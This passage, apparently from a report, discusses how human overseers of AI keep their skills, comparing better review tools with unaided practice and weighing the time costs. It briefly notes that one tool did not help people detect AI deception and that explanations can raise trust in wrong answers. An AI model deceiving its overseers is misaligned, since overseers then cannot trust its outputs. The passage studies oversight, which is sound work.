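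People who work with AI every day still report having to steer it. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) covers a data-science competition in which several teams said that accepting AI-written pipelines uncritically made their results worse. Some of the best teams diagnosed the problems themselves and had AI write the code. These are the teams' own accounts, and they may have exaggerated their contribution.

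Anthropic's December 2025 study of its own engineers raised the same problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. Supervising Claude requires coding skills that may atrophy as Claude does more of the coding. The study relied heavily on self-reports, so it shows that engineers recognise the risk but does not measure how much skill they have lost.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances needed to align AI systems so well with human intentions that they no longer need close oversight. Some people expect AI systems to reach that point, but an organisation would still need a way to find out that they had. If it relied on other AI systems to check, it would have to trust those systems instead.

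The case against keeping humans skilled is therefore convincing for many routine checks, where AI already does better and mistakes do little harm. Organisations will probably need fewer human overseers as a result. Those who remain will handle unusual cases and test the automated checkers, which will take more skill than the average reviewer has now.

### Better tools or more practice?

A company with a limited budget might do better to improve its overseers' tools than to have them practice unaided, because tools help from the first day and the benefit of unaided practice is still unproven. In the study by Xu and colleagues, breaking hard questions about long texts into smaller parts, and asking people only about the parts where the AI was unsure, raised accuracy by 25 points. No training schedule has produced a comparable gain for overseers.

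The same method did not help people detect deception, possibly because it broke down what a conversation was about without addressing whether the AI was being deceptive. Tools can also stop working as their users change, as the later fact-checking results show. People's unaided accuracy rose by 7.6 points between the first and last rounds, while the best tool had added four points on the difficult cases. These figures come from different sets of sentences, and practice may not explain the whole increase, but they give no reason to assume that tools always help more than practice does.

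Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools are necessary, but they point out that an explanation helps only if the overseer has the skill and attention to evaluate it. Otherwise, it can make people trust a wrong answer more. Recchia and colleagues also found that people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

A company needs records of its engineers' unaided judgments to choose good tools. If it spends its whole budget on tools and collects no such records, it can't tell whether a new version of the critic makes its engineers better or only replaces them.

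### Can overseers spare the time?

AI systems are producing more work for people to check, and withdrawing help slows the checking down. Suppose the engineer reviews 2,000 changes a year, records a first verdict on 30% of them, and spends ten extra minutes on each verdict. That adds 100 hours a year, or 300 if the number of changes triples, when the engineer is already struggling to keep up. A hurried first verdict would then be of little use as practice or as a check on the critic.

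The company could fix the number of first verdicts instead of the percentage. How accurately they measure the engineer's skill depends on how many there are, so 600 verdicts are about as informative in a year with 6,000 changes as in one with 2,000. Huang and Vishnoi's skill-decay model would predict more decay as the unaided share fell, because in that model people forget a little with each task they delegate. But real forgetting probably depends more on how much time has passed.

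Switching to a different AI system might free more time than unaided practice takes. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on audits of patient records and calculated how many cases people would have to review for the combined results to reach 76% reliability. Two agents were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but people would have to review 39.2% of cases with the first and 29.6% with the second, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 cases. A company that switched from the first to the second could use part of the time saved for unaided practice and still finish its checks sooner.
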